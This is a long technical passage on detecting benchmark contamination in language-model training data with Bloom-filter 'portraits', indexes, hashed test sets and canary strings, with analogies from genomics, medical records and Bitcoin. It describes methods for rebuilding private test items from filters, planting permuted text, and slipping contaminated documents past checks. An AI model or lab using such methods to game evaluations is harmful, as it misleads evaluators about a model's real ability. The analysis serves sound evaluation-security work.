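The portrait of the Pile is 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, with a false positive rate of 10^-3. It uses about 14 bits per tile, which matches the standard formula. Building it took about 12 hours on one machine with 40 cores and 140 GB of memory.

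Marone and Van Durme used it to check the test sets of WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation. They looked up the reference translations rather than the English source texts, which are usually published news articles. The longest chain, at 700 characters, came from a 2013 French test, and most other long chains also came from older tests. An exception was the 2020 English–Inuktitut test, which had a 300-character chain. One whole document from that test was in the Pile.

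The filter can't show how the document got into the Pile. The document's label in the test set suggests that it is a newspaper article from September 2019, so the Pile may contain the original article rather than a leaked copy of the test. The effect on a translation benchmark could be similar, since the model may have seen the reference text either way.

The researchers also measured overlap as the length of the longest chain divided by the number of hits expected if the corpus contained the whole text. XSum, a set of summaries taken from BBC articles, scored 40%. A collection of annotated sentences whose licence forbids redistribution scored 8%, and they found some of its files on GitHub. Checking 136,000 texts took 16.5 seconds.

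Their second portrait takes up 26 GB and covers the 800 GB of code used to train StarCoder, an open programming model. They built it after StarCoder's developers had removed test items from the data. A filter built before that removal would flag items that the model never saw. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an extension for a popular code editor that uses this portrait to warn programmers when the model's output overlaps its training data.

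Both portraits are available through a website, which sends anything typed into it to a server. An evaluator with private items would therefore need a copy of the filter file to check them locally.

A later portrait covers Stack v2, a larger collection of code. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used this portrait to sort test examples by whether a model had seen them. Each example was a one-line bug in a Java program, paired with its fix. For 67% of the pairs, neither version appeared in the training data. Models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fix, especially when the training data contained the bug.

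The paper compares the portrait's 90 GB with 68 TB for the full dataset, which makes the filter look more compact than it is. At 14.4 bits per tile, 90 GB has room for about 50 billion tiles, or 2.5 TB of text. The portrait therefore probably covers the filtered code that developers train on, and its size is again 3% to 4% of the text.

The study also shows that short items are hard to check. Most single lines of code fall below the 99-character minimum, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues padded them on both sides with the surrounding code, enough that any matching tile covers at least half of the line. However, a bug and its fix may differ by only a few characters, and the match may come from the half they share. Many benchmark questions are also short, and they have no surrounding text to use as padding.

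### Scaling to ten trillion tokens

At four characters per token, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 40 trillion characters, or 800 billion tiles. At 14.4 bits per tile, the filter would take up 1.4 TB. Using the Pile's ratio of filter size to corpus size, 3%, gives a lower estimate of 1.2 TB, because some tiles repeat and the filter stores them only once. A filter of either size would fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive.

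Building the filter would take two to three weeks at the speed of the machine that processed the Pile, or less if the lab divided the work. The machine would also need enough memory to hold the whole filter, unless the lab split it into parts.

A filter for contamination checks has to include text that occurs only once in the corpus, because otherwise it would miss a benchmark item that leaked once. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, cut a filter of the Pile's 10-grams from 40.5 GB to 1.6 GB by storing only those that occur more than once. This suited their aim of stopping a model from reproducing its training data, since models mostly memorise repeated text.

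A false positive rate of 10^-3 is workable here because the evaluator makes so few look-ups. For 1,000 items of 400 characters, it makes 351,000 and can expect 351 false hits, against 10 billion when the lab scans its corpus. Chaining then removes nearly all of them:

| Hits required, 50 characters apart | Clean items flagged by accident, out of 1,000 | Shortest copy certain to qualify |
|---|---|---|
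| 1 | about 300 | 99 characters |
| 2 | 0.3 | 149 characters |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 199 characters |

At about two random reads per look-up, a drive that manages 80,000 reads per second would finish the whole check in about nine seconds.

Marone and Van Durme tested the error rate on New York Times articles from August 2023, which are newer than the Pile. They measured a rate of 7 × 10^-4, slightly better than the design rate, and found no chains. Some hits were real matches, such as the string "National Counterintelligence and Security Center,", which is exactly 50 characters long. With chaining, familiar names and quotations are likely to cause more trouble than filter errors.

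Short items don't benefit from chaining. A 99-character query has 50 windows, and an exact copy usually produces only one hit, so the evaluator has to accept single hits. About 5% of unseen queries of that length would then match by accident. For a benchmark of short questions, the lab would need to build the filter with a lower error rate. Each tenfold reduction in that rate adds about 9 GB to the Pile portrait.

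### What a published filter gives away

Anyone who has the filter file can compute the hashes and so test guesses about the corpus offline. Marone and Van Durme acknowledge this and describe the privacy a Bloom filter offers as "better than nothing," a phrase they borrow from another group.

Tiling makes it harder to reconstruct unknown text. If the filter contained every n-gram, someone who knew the start of a document could extend it one character at a time. With tiles, they have to guess the next 50 characters at once. If each character of English carries about one bit, a common rough estimate, an average tile would take around 10^15 guesses. At a false positive rate of 10^-3, about a trillion of those guesses would match by accident.

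The filter protects predictable text much less. Suppose someone knows all of a record except a four-digit number in the middle of a tile. Matches on the neighbouring tiles show where that tile starts and ends, so they can test each of the 10,000 possible numbers with one look-up. The correct number matches, along with about ten others. At a false-positive rate of 10^-6, the correct number would usually be the only match. A lower false-positive rate therefore helps the evaluator with short items but also exposes more of the corpus.

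A competitor wouldn't have to guess text that is already on the web. It could run a public web crawl through the filter and see which pages the lab had kept. A 3,000-character page contains 60 tiles, so a page in the corpus would produce a long chain of hits, and a discarded one at most a few scattered hits. The competitor would miss some pages if the two companies extracted text differently, but it would still recover most of the lab's selection of web data, which labs spend heavily on making.

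The competitor could also look up samples from books, code repositories or commercial datasets and estimate how much of each the lab had used.

An attack on GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, shows how much yes-or-no answers can reveal about a product already in use. Copilot has an optional filter that blocks output matching public code. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this filter to find out when GitHub had collected the training data. They tested whether Copilot, with the filter on, would still produce code from successive changes to a popular project. It could produce all the code added after October 2021, so that code was not in the data.

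In a separate experiment on a public language model, Debenedetti and colleagues used the same kind of filter to extract private cryptographic keys from the training set. The attack can work even if the model hasn't memorised the keys. In both experiments they had to probe the filter through a model's output, but the holder of a published portrait could query the filter directly.

### Why labs haven't published one

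Marone and Van Durme argue that proprietary labs could in principle release a portrait without revealing their exact training data, because the file contains only hashes of some substrings. This is largely true of private text that nobody can guess, but not of the lab's choice of public text, which may be what it most wants to hide.

No proprietary lab appears to have released such a filter, and the known examples come from open projects. The largest may be *Software Heritage content membership filters*, a set of downloadable filters from June 2026 that cover 29.3 billion files in a public archive of source code. Each filter is 70 GB and has a false positive rate of 10^-4. They show that distributing a filter this large is practical, but they store hashes of whole files, so they can't find a benchmark question inside a longer file.

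Even developers who release their models' weights seldom disclose this much. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. None met the criterion for overlap between training and test data, though it is a strict one that reporting overlap for a few selected benchmarks doesn't satisfy. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same model family, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six.

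Copyright gives labs another reason not to publish a portrait. The bill *California AB 412* would let copyright owners submit digital fingerprints of their works to a developer, who would have 30 days to assess whether each work was likely to have been used in training. A portrait would let any author run a similar check immediately, without proving ownership or telling the lab.

A long chain of matches could then become evidence in a lawsuit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that the law has not settled whether training on copyrighted works without permission is fair use. Until it does, a lab that publishes a portrait is helping potential opponents without being able to estimate the cost. Authors would see that help as a reason to demand a portrait.

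Critics of the bill also object to the work involved. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* calls the obligations on developers unworkable and says the bill favours large copyright owners, who can better afford to sue. The software industry group BSA (2026) argues that many companies lack the necessary records because they clean, replace and rebuild their datasets during development, and privacy law may require them to delete some data.

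This objection is strong for existing models but weaker for new ones, because a lab could build the filter while it still has the final training text. Deleting a document would still be difficult, because tiles share bits in a Bloom filter and removing one document could remove parts of others. The lab would have to rebuild the whole filter, and it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

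To allow a contamination check without publishing the filter, the lab could lend it to one evaluator under a contract that forbids other uses, or let the evaluator run it on an offline computer. Either arrangement would avoid most of the commercial and legal risk, but the lab would have to trust the evaluator, and outsiders couldn't repeat the check.

### False chains and missing documents

Chaining assumes that matched tiles appeared in the corpus in the same order as in the query. Someone who knows the tile length can exploit this. The nonsense document "oatnoesoslnleavatrai" contains the four tiles of the Oslo sentence in reverse order. If it were in the corpus, a check of the original sentence would produce four hits in a row and falsely indicate a copy.

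Marone and Van Durme call this a permutation attack and consider it very unlikely to happen by accident. A rival could do it deliberately by posting scrambled questions from a public benchmark on the web, hoping that a lab would collect them and appear to have trained on the test. The attack is harder with a private benchmark because the attacker needs the questions first. The evaluator can't rule it out from the filter alone, since only the lab can look up the document.

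An incomplete filter is a more serious problem. If the lab leaves the contaminated documents out of the filter, the evaluator will see only that the benchmark items don't match.

The evaluator can catch some failures by first looking up text that should be in the corpus, such as well-known Wikipedia articles. It can also estimate how much text the filter holds from the share of bits that are still 0, which falls as the lab adds tiles. If the lab says it trained on 10 trillion tokens but the filter holds tiles for only 6 trillion, the evaluator should ask the lab to explain the difference.

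Neither test would reveal that a few thousand documents were missing, and a lab could add random strings to bring the count back up. Proving that the filter covers the real corpus requires another tool, such as an accumulator.

### Search indexes that show the context

A searchable index gives much more information than a Bloom filter. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built one for 46 TB of public web text. The index counts exactly how often any string occurs and retrieves the documents that contain it, usually within seconds. It covers every position in the text, so it has no tile boundaries and finds any exact copy of a 50-character string.

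The index is about 44% of the size of the text, roughly 15 times as large as a portrait. It is also a compressed copy of the text, and the software can rebuild whole documents from it, so a lab that published the index would be publishing its corpus.

Xu and colleagues used it to check 24 benchmarks. They took 50-character strings from each question or passage, starting a new one at each word, and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB training dataset, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU items and 40.1% of the sampled SQuAD items were dirty.

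They could then read the matching documents and use a language model to sort the cases. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the same format as the benchmark. Another 10.9% appeared without the answer, which is less likely to help a model. About 1% were coincidences. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a benchmark question that also appeared in unrelated dialogue. An evaluator using a portrait can't distinguish these cases without also looking up the question and answer together, which works only if the wording and order match.

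Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes results for successive web crawls, which can differ sharply. The share of dirty items in GSM8K rose from 0.7% in one crawl of 2025 to 74.2% in the next, then fell to 7.3% in the one after. A few pages hosting the whole test could cause such a jump, and someone with access to the index could find them.

To add a benchmark, the evaluator has to upload a file of its items or name a public dataset, and the site publishes the contamination rate. This suits a public benchmark, but using it for a private one would give the questions to whoever runs the server. If a lab ran such a service for its own corpus, it would receive the items the evaluator wanted to keep from it.

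An evaluator could avoid this by building its own index of the public web. Xu and colleagues needed 50 days on a single machine to index their 46 TB, and the index took up 20 TB. The evaluator could then check which test items are already online while keeping the items private. It would still not know which of the pages containing them a particular lab used, or whether the items had reached the lab through licensed data, user conversations or an earlier run of the test.

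## Giving a lab a filter of the private test set

Because only the lab can scan its own corpus, the evaluator might send it a Bloom filter or a list of hashes instead of the private test items. For the example test set of 1,000 items, with 88 13-grams in each, the filter would be about 630 kB at a false positive rate of 10^-12. The lab could then check all of its data and delete the matching documents without showing anyone the corpus.

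This is only a proposal, and no evaluator appears to have released a hashed or Bloom-filtered private test set for labs to scan with. The developers of *K2-Horizon* scan their corpus for hashed n-grams, but they compute the hashes from public items they already have in plain text, so the hashing hides nothing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more work on evaluating models on private or encrypted test sets. *TRUCE* (2024) describes one method, which uses secure computation to hide the items from the model's owner. The evaluator also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the test set and later proves that the evaluation used the same items, but the lab can't use that commitment to scan its training data.

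### Confirming a guess

A lab that has the filter can use it to check guessed n-grams as well as n-grams from its corpus. The filter returns yes for a test question whether the question came from a web page or from a program that guessed it. The lab can do this guessing offline, where the evaluator can't see it, and the evaluator can't take the filter back.

A filter of overlapping n-grams lets the lab guess a 100-token question one token at a time, whereas guessing it all at once would be hopeless.

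### Rebuilding an item one token at a time

The filter for the Oslo sentence holds four 3-grams, starting with "a train leaves" and "train leaves oslo". Someone who knows only the words "a train" can try every possible third word. The filter returns no for "a train stops" but yes for "a train leaves". They then try every word after "train leaves" and continue until they have the whole sentence.

For the example test set, suppose the lab knows the first 12 tokens of an item and its tokeniser has a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens. The lab looks up the 13-gram formed by each possible next token. The filter always returns yes for the right token, and it also returns yes for about V·ε wrong ones. Each false positive starts a false branch that the lab also has to extend, and each false branch produces about V·ε more at the next step. After j steps, one false branch becomes (V·ε)^j branches on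 average. False branches therefore die out if ε is below 1/V, or 10^-5, and multiply if it is above.

At ε = 10^-6, V·ε is 0.1, so there are on average about 0.11 false branches alongside the true one at any time. Finding the other 88 tokens takes about 88 × 100,000 × 1.11, or 9.8 million look-ups. At a million look-ups per second, one processor core would need about ten seconds for the item and just under three hours for the whole test.

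At ε = 10^-3, the same search fails, because each step multiplies the false branches by 100. But the lab can use a language model to pick the 100 most likely next tokens and try only those. Each false branch then again produces an average of 0.1 more, and an item takes about 9,800 look-ups. Sometimes the right token won't be on the shortlist, and every branch soon ends. The lab can then go back and try the whole vocabulary for that one step. This adds about 100 false branches, which the shortlist cuts to ten, then one, and then usually none.

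| False positive rate | Growth of false branches per step, all 100,000 tokens | Growth per step, 100 likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | × 10,000 | × 10 |
| 10^-3 | × 100 | × 0.1 |
| 10^-6 | × 0.1 | × 0.0001 |
| 10^-12 | × 10^-7 | × 10^-10 |

The low error rates that make the filter useful for scanning also make it easy to rebuild the test items. Even if an attacker tries the whole vocabulary, rebuilding all 1,000 items takes about 10^10 look-ups, a thousandth of the number needed to scan the corpus as intended.

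### Where the first tokens come from

The lab needs a starting point, which it can get from a template. Many benchmarks open every question with the same instruction, and evaluators often publish a few sample items. From a shared opening of 12 tokens, the lab can reach every item that begins with it by following each true continuation where the items differ.

A lab that has already run the test on its own servers has the questions and needs only the answers. For a multiple-choice item, it can join the end of the question to each of the four options and see which combination the filter returns yes for. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving the answers out of the filter. The lab could still rebuild the questions of a test it had never run and have experts answer them.

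The scan also gives the lab starting points. If a question writer borrowed a sentence from a web page, the lab's scan will find that sentence. The lab can then extend it in both directions, since guessing the previous token is no harder than guessing the next, until it has the whole item, including parts the writer invented that have never been online. The evaluator can't prevent this without also preventing the check from finding partial copies.

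A lab could even start without knowing any of the test's text. If text carries one bit of information per character, or about four per token, guessing a particular 13-gram would take about 2^52 tries, or 5 × 10^15. But a guess can match any of the 88,000 stored n-grams, so a language model writing plausible text on the test's subject might get its first hit after about 5 × 10^10 tries. This estimate is crude, and unusual wording would raise it, but a company that trains on trillions of tokens could make that many guesses.

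Sharing a filter instead of the plain-text items prevents accidental contamination, because a model would learn nothing useful from the filter if it ended up in a training corpus. But a filter of overlapping n-grams offers little more protection than plain text against a lab that wants the items.

### The same structure in genomics

Biologists do this kind of reconstruction on purpose. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short overlapping fragments, which a program called an assembler joins. Many assemblers split the fragments into k-mers, or runs of k letters, and link any two that overlap by k − 1 letters to form a de Bruijn graph. *Using cascading Bloom filters to improve the memory usage* explains that the set of k-mers defines the whole graph. A program that can only check whether a k-mer is in the set can therefore still follow a sequence by trying each of the four DNA letters at every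 step.

*Scaling metagenome sequence assembly with probabilistic de Bruijn graphs* (2011) describes a Bloom filter of k-mers that cut the memory needed to assemble DNA from a soil sample nearly 40-fold. At low error rates, false positives only add small side branches to the graph. As the rate approaches a threshold (near 0.18 for k = 31), the branches abruptly join up and connect unrelated sequences.

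A branching calculation gives the same number. Each k-mer has four possible successors. If at least one of them returns yes, the walk can also go backwards from it to three other k-mers, which differ from the original only in their first letter. The expected number of new k-mers reached by accident is therefore

4ε + 3ε(1 − (1 − ε)^4),

which equals 1 at ε ≈ 0.18. The limit is so much higher than the 10^-5 for text because DNA has only four letters to try.

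Below the threshold, false positives do little damage. *MegaGTA* measured this by running an assembler that works from a Bloom filter on DNA from the soil around plant roots. With a 256 GB filter, 0.02% of the assembled sequences contained a false k-mer, compared with 0.39% at 128 GB and over 10% at 64 GB.

An assembler can also remove the critical false positives, the ones a walk from a real k-mer would run into. Chikhi and Rizk (2013) added a structure that does this in *Space-efficient and exact de Bruijn graph representation based on a Bloom filter*. Their program assembled a human genome in 23 hours with 5.7 GB of memory, while existing representations of the graph needed at least 30 GB. According to *Reference-free compression of high throughput sequencing data*, the correction raised storage from about 4 bits per k-mer to about 13, and a later design reduced it to 8. If an evaluator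 sent labs a list of known false positives to save them from reading false alarms, the list would also help anyone trying to rebuild the test items by the same method.

Assemblers have one advantage over a lab, which is that the DNA fragments give them as many starting points as they need.

### Attacks on filters of patients' names

Medical researchers have used Bloom filters to hide personal data, and others have broken them. Hospitals and cancer registries often need to find records of the same patient without exchanging names. They can't rely on hashes of full names, because the hashes won't match if one institution has misspelt the name. They can split each name into pairs of letters and put each patient's pairs into a small Bloom filter. Two spellings of a name share most of their pairs, so their filters are similar. A third party can then compare the filters to match the records. Researchers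 have tested the method on 26 million hospital admission records.

The data owners keep the hash functions secret, so the third party can't simply look up a guessed name. In *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records*, Kroll and Steinmetzer (2018) showed that the third party could recover many of the names anyway. They recount two earlier attacks on filters that each encoded a single name. One used a constraint solver to recover about 11% of a sample of 20,000 forenames, and the other recovered about 12% of a set of German surnames by hand. An attack on filters that combined several fields had failed, so its developers supposed that combining fields offered protection.

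Kroll and Steinmetzer simulated 100,000 German patients, each with a forename, a surname and a place of birth, and put all three fields into one filter of 1,000 bits. Each letter pair set up to 20 bits. Their attack had three steps:

1. **Find the bit pattern of each letter pair.** The filters used the shortcut of deriving all the hash functions from two, so the bits for a pair lie at regular intervals, and there are only about a million possible patterns. For each pattern, the program took all the filters that contained it and kept the bits they had in common. If only the pattern itself remained, it probably belonged to a letter pair. The program found 1,776 patterns, out of a possible 2,187.
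2. **Work out which pair each pattern stands for.** Some pairs often occur together, as SC and CH do in German surnames. The program counted how often the patterns occurred together and compared the counts with those for letter pairs in a comparable set of names. It started by matching patterns to pairs in order of frequency, then swapped assignments for as long as the fit improved. This took about 402 minutes on a notebook computer.
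3. **Turn the letter pairs back into names.** The program compared the pairs in each filter with lists of common names and towns.

The attack recovered 99.7% of the places of birth, 73.9% of the surnames and 59.6% of the forenames. It recovered all three for 44% of the patients. The patients were simulated, and the comparison data matched their names closely, so real records might be harder to recover. The first step also depends on the hashing shortcut, and Kroll and Steinmetzer thought that random hash positions or added noise could make the filters safer. Tirmazi cites later attacks, including two from 2022 on counting Bloom filters, which store small counts instead of single bits. One of these two assumes an attacker who can only send queries.

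The attack on names needs many filters in which the same few elements recur, so it doesn't transfer directly to a test set, where most 13-grams occur in only one item. But an evaluator who wanted to catch edited copies might make a separate filter for each item and fill it with single words or short phrases. That would be much closer to the design that Kroll and Steinmetzer broke, and a secret key might not protect it.

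### Secret keys and slow hashes

A secret key stops offline guessing of test items, but it also stops the lab from scanning its training data on its own. If the lab sends its queries to the evaluator instead, any limit high enough to allow the scan's 10^13 queries would also allow the roughly 10^7 needed to rebuild the test with a language model.

Slow hashes fail for the same reason. Websites use them to protect passwords because a user barely notices the delay at login, while an attacker faces it on each of billions of guesses. Here, a lab needs far more look-ups to scan its corpus honestly than to rebuild the test items. If each hash took a millisecond, the scan would take more than 300 core-years, but the lab could rebuild all 1,000 items on one core in under three hours.

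### Higher error rates and wider strides

The evaluator can instead put less information in the filter by raising its false-positive rate ε, the share of wrong guesses for which it returns yes. Each stored n-gram gives someone guessing log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 10 bits at ε = 10^-3. At stride 1, each new token adds one n-gram. A token of English carries about 4 bits, so the filter contains more than enough information to rebuild the item. For it to contain too little, ε would have to be above 2^-4, or about 6%.

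The scan could still work at such a high error rate. With ε = 0.1, requiring 12 successive matches would reduce the false alarms to about ten, although the scan would miss copies shorter than 24 tokens. But this error rate gives the test items little protection, and none if the lab's language model predicts the text well enough to need only 3 bits per token. Test questions are full of standard phrases, which language models keep getting better at predicting.

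A wider stride protects the test set better, as in a Data Portrait, because the lab has to guess several tokens at once. The table shows how many guesses the lab needs to find the next stored 13-gram, for ordinary text at 4 bits per token and predictable text at 2 bits.

| Stride | Guesses, ordinary text | Guesses, predictable text | Shortest exact copy certain to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 13 tokens |
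| 4 | 65,000 | 256 | 16 tokens |
| 8 | 4 billion | 65,000 | 20 tokens |
| 13 | 5 × 10^15 | 67 million | 25 tokens |

At stride 13, the filter stores only seven n-grams from a 100-token item. With ε = 10^-3, these contain about 70 bits of information, while the text contains about 400. If the item's wording is original, the lab could not recover all of it from the filter, even with unlimited computing. The lab could still confirm a complete guess, since a wrong one would pass all seven tests with a probability of only 10^-21. It could also fill in short gaps, such as a number in a question it mostly knows.

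The drawback is a cruder check. To reduce the false alarms in the full scan to about ten, the lab has to require four hits in a row, 13 tokens apart. The check is then guaranteed to find a copy only if it is exact and at least 64 tokens long. Changing one word in the middle of the item breaks the fourth n-gram and leaves two runs of three, so the check misses the copy. A filter like this is the most defensible version of the proposal for long items with original wording, but it finds little besides long verbatim copies.

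### Storing only a few n-grams

The evaluator could go further and store only three n-grams from each item, chosen at random and far apart. The lab then has no chain to follow, and each hit reveals only 13 tokens. Without chains to rule out false positives, the filter needs an error rate of about 10^-12, but it would still be only 22 kB.

This filter stores only three of the item's 88 13-grams, so it is less likely to recognise an edited copy. If each token has a 10% chance of being changed, a given 13-gram survives a quarter of the time. At least one of the three stored 13-grams survives in about 59% of copies, compared with about 99% if all 88 were stored.

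A lab that wanted to keep contaminated documents could also change one word in each matching passage and scan again. The filter would no longer flag the passages, but the model would still learn the test items. This works against any filter the lab can query on its own, and is easiest when the filter holds few n-grams.

### Differentially private filters

Tirmazi proposes adding random noise to the set before building the filter, using either of two methods from surveys on sensitive subjects. A Warner filter includes each real element with probability p, which is above one half, and every other possible element with probability 1 − p. A Mangat filter includes all the real elements, and it includes every other possible element with probability 1 − p.

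A Warner filter satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one element can affect the result. Adding or removing one element changes the probability of any given filter by a factor of at most p/(1 − p), which is 9 when p = 0.9. At that setting, a match is only modest evidence that an n-gram is in the test, but the filter misses a tenth of the real n-grams. A Mangat filter has no false negatives, so a "no" still proves that a guess was wrong, and the privacy guarantee is one-sided.

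Adding this noise is impractical for text, because the evaluator has to draw it from every possible element. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^65 possible 13-grams, and nobody can add a tenth of them to a filter. The evaluator could draw the noise from a shorter list, such as the n-grams in a public web crawl, but about a tenth of ordinary web text would then match. Tirmazi doesn't count these matches as false positives when analyzing error rates, but they would mislead a lab as much as false positives would.

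The guarantee also covers only one n-gram, and an item has 88. The factors multiply, so with p = 0.9 the bound for a whole item is 9^88, or about 10^84, which gives no protection. To keep the factor for a whole item down to 9, the evaluator would have to set p at about 0.506. A complete copy of an item would then produce 44.5 hits on average and an unrelated passage 43.5, with random variation of about five either way. Better noise wouldn't solve this, because the lab must be able to tell whether an item is in the test to find copies of it, and differential privacy for a whole item makes that nearly impossible.

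### Canary strings

Letting a lab confirm its guesses does no harm if it has no realistic chance of guessing correctly. A canary string is a long random identifier that developers put in benchmark files so that labs can find copies and remove them from training data. Guessing a random 128-bit string would take around 10^38 attempts. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends including a canary string or encrypting the test files. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) argues for encryption, even with the key published alongside, but only as a guard against crawlers that aren't deliberately looking for the test.

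Canary strings are usually public, but an evaluator could hide a secret one in each private item and send labs only the hashes. The evaluator would have to add each string to the filter whole, because a lab could rebuild even a random string one token at a time from overlapping n-grams. A match would be strong evidence that a copy of the test file had leaked. The method would miss a web page from which a question writer borrowed a sentence, and any copy of the test file with the strings removed.

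The canary approach also depends on labs filtering for the strings, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Anthropic reports that for Claude Opus 4.5 it dropped documents containing either of two well-known canaries, one of them from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. But *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that the model can reproduce the BIG-bench canary. It also reports that Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on canaries. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably produce the BIG-bench string too, and took this as a sign of training on benchmark data. That inference is uncertain because the string also appears in other posts, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out, and a secret canary would avoid this ambiguity.

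Filtering on canaries also misses any copy that doesn't carry one. Anthropic found rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, in the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, along with solutions. On one question, the model's faulty reasoning led it to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, but it gave the total as 237, the correct answer to the question. Alex Turner describes another leak, in which about 250,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment entered Claude 4's pretraining data from the public web. Anthropic has since committed to adding canaries to such transcripts.

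### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies hashing to test answers, which are much easier to guess. It proposes this for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, where publishing the answers would do harm. The evaluator publishes the questions in plain text and only a hash of each answer. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and comparing them with the published hashes.

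Experts write the questions and hash their own answers. Before hashing, they add the question to the answer as a salt, so that nobody can prepare one table of hashes for all the questions. Other experts answer the same questions independently, and the evaluator keeps only the questions on which enough of the hashes match. Two wordings of the same answer have unrelated hashes, so each question needs a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess, because anyone can find the answer to a yes-or-no question by computing two hashes.

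Slow hashing makes sense here. Bricman suggests settings at which one processor core computes about one hash per minute. At that rate, an honest user, who needs one hash per question, can check 1,000 questions in about 17 hours. Someone trying a list of 10,000 chemical names needs about a week for each question.

A language model can shorten that list as well. If the right answer is among its 100 best guesses, finding it takes less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges this weakness and says slow hashing and salting are the only defences against it. Revealing only the number of correct answers wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the count fell.

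## Bitcoin wallets: what false positives and repeated queries reveal

Raising the false positive rate of a released filter can protect the test items in it, because a match is then weaker evidence that an item is in the test set. Bitcoin wallets used this idea from 2012 to hide payment addresses. It gave them very little privacy, partly because a wallet often sent out several filters of nearly the same set of addresses. An evaluator that issued a new filter after each revision of a benchmark would make the same mistake.

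### How wallets used the filter

Bitcoin records all payments in a public ledger, the blockchain. *Applying Private Information Retrieval to Lightweight Bitcoin Clients* (Qin, Hadass and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as about 210 GB, too much for most phones. A light wallet therefore requests the payments that concern it from a full node, a computer that stores the whole ledger.

*BIP 37* (Hearn and Corallo, 2012) lets a wallet request its transactions from a node without sending a list of its addresses. The wallet puts the addresses in a Bloom filter and sends that to the node, which forwards every transaction that matches. Some transactions match by accident, and these false positives are meant to hide the real matches. The wallet chooses the false positive rate. A higher rate hides the real matches better, but the wallet has to download more transactions it doesn't need.

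Most of these wallets ran on phones with limited bandwidth and chose low false-positive rates. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Transaction bloom filtering*, they essentially gave their address lists to any node they contacted.

### What one filter revealed

A node can test every address on the blockchain, so it doesn't have to guess addresses. If N matches belong to the wallet and F are false positives, a match picked at random belongs to the wallet with probability N/(N + F). Gervais, Karame and colleagues (2014), in *On the privacy provisions of bloom filters in lightweight bitcoin clients*, found that a wallet with fewer than 20 addresses risked revealing almost all of them.

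*Privacy in BitcoinJ* (Nick, 2015) explains why false positives did almost nothing to hide a wallet's keys in BitcoinJ, a software library behind several popular wallets. A new wallet had 271 public keys, from which it derived its addresses. BitcoinJ inserted each key and its hash into the filter, for a total of 542 elements. It sized the filter for 642 elements at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and the spare room lowered the actual rate to 0.0146%. A node could test both the key and its hash, so a key from outside the wallet passed only if both matched by accident, which had a probability of 2 × 10^-8.

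Nick had collected about 56 million keys from the blockchain. Testing each key once would have produced about 8,200 false matches, enough to partly hide the 271 real keys, but the double test reduced the false matches to about 1.2.

Small wallets had even less protection. With 20 keys, the same sizing rule produces a filter built for 140 elements that holds only 40, so the false positive rate falls to about 1.5 × 10^-8 before the node makes the second test. This is consistent with the 2014 finding.

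Nick adds that two keys close together in the network of payments are more likely to have the same owner. False matches are scattered at random, so a node can discount them. Test items have the same weakness, because a question's real n-grams overlap to form a sentence, unlike accidental matches. Nick quotes Mike Hearn, who created BitcoinJ and co-wrote the 2012 design, on why this is difficult to fix: "lying consistently is hard".

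### Why a second filter revealed more

BitcoinJ used a random number to vary the hash functions, but kept it only in temporary memory. After a restart, the wallet sent a filter with the same keys but different false positives. It also built a new filter when it had created many new keys or was receiving too many unwanted transactions. Anyone with two of these filters could keep only the keys that matched both.

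The table shows how quickly this removes false matches among 56 million keys, with a single test of each key per filter.

| Different filters collected | False matches at a rate of 0.05% | False matches at a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 14 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 7,000 |
| 5 | practically none | 18 |

Raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold only means the attacker needs a few more filters. Gervais and colleagues likewise found that restarts and additional filters made the leak worse. Filters were also easy to collect. Nick ran 20 programs that only listened for them and gathered 70,000 distinct filters in just over two months.

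### What replaced the wallet filters

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, stopped serving these filters by default in November 2019, and Learn Bitcoin's *Bloom Filter* lists the service as still off by default in October 2026. *Bitcoin Core to disable Bloom-based Filtering by default* attributes the change to denial of service, not privacy, because an attacker could send filters that made a node do a lot of work.

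In a newer design, the node instead publishes a compact filter of the addresses in each block, which is a batch of transactions. The wallet tests its own addresses against that filter and downloads the whole block if one matches. These downloads reveal to the node which blocks the wallet requested, but not which addresses it tested.

Even downloading whole blocks can leak a wallet's addresses over time. In *Privacy Comparison for Bitcoin Light Client Implementations*, Kotzer and Rottenstreich simulated wallets using the blocks from April 2023, assuming that one node sees every download. The node can rule out any address that appears in a block the wallet skipped, and it can suspect addresses that keep appearing in the blocks the wallet fetched. For a wallet with 10 addresses, 11% of the node's best guesses were right after one day and 26% after 30 days. For a wallet with 100 addresses, which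 downloads many more blocks, 8% were right after 30 days.

Similarly, an evaluator with a filter of the lab's corpus can test its items privately, but asking the lab to look up or delete the document behind a match reveals the item.

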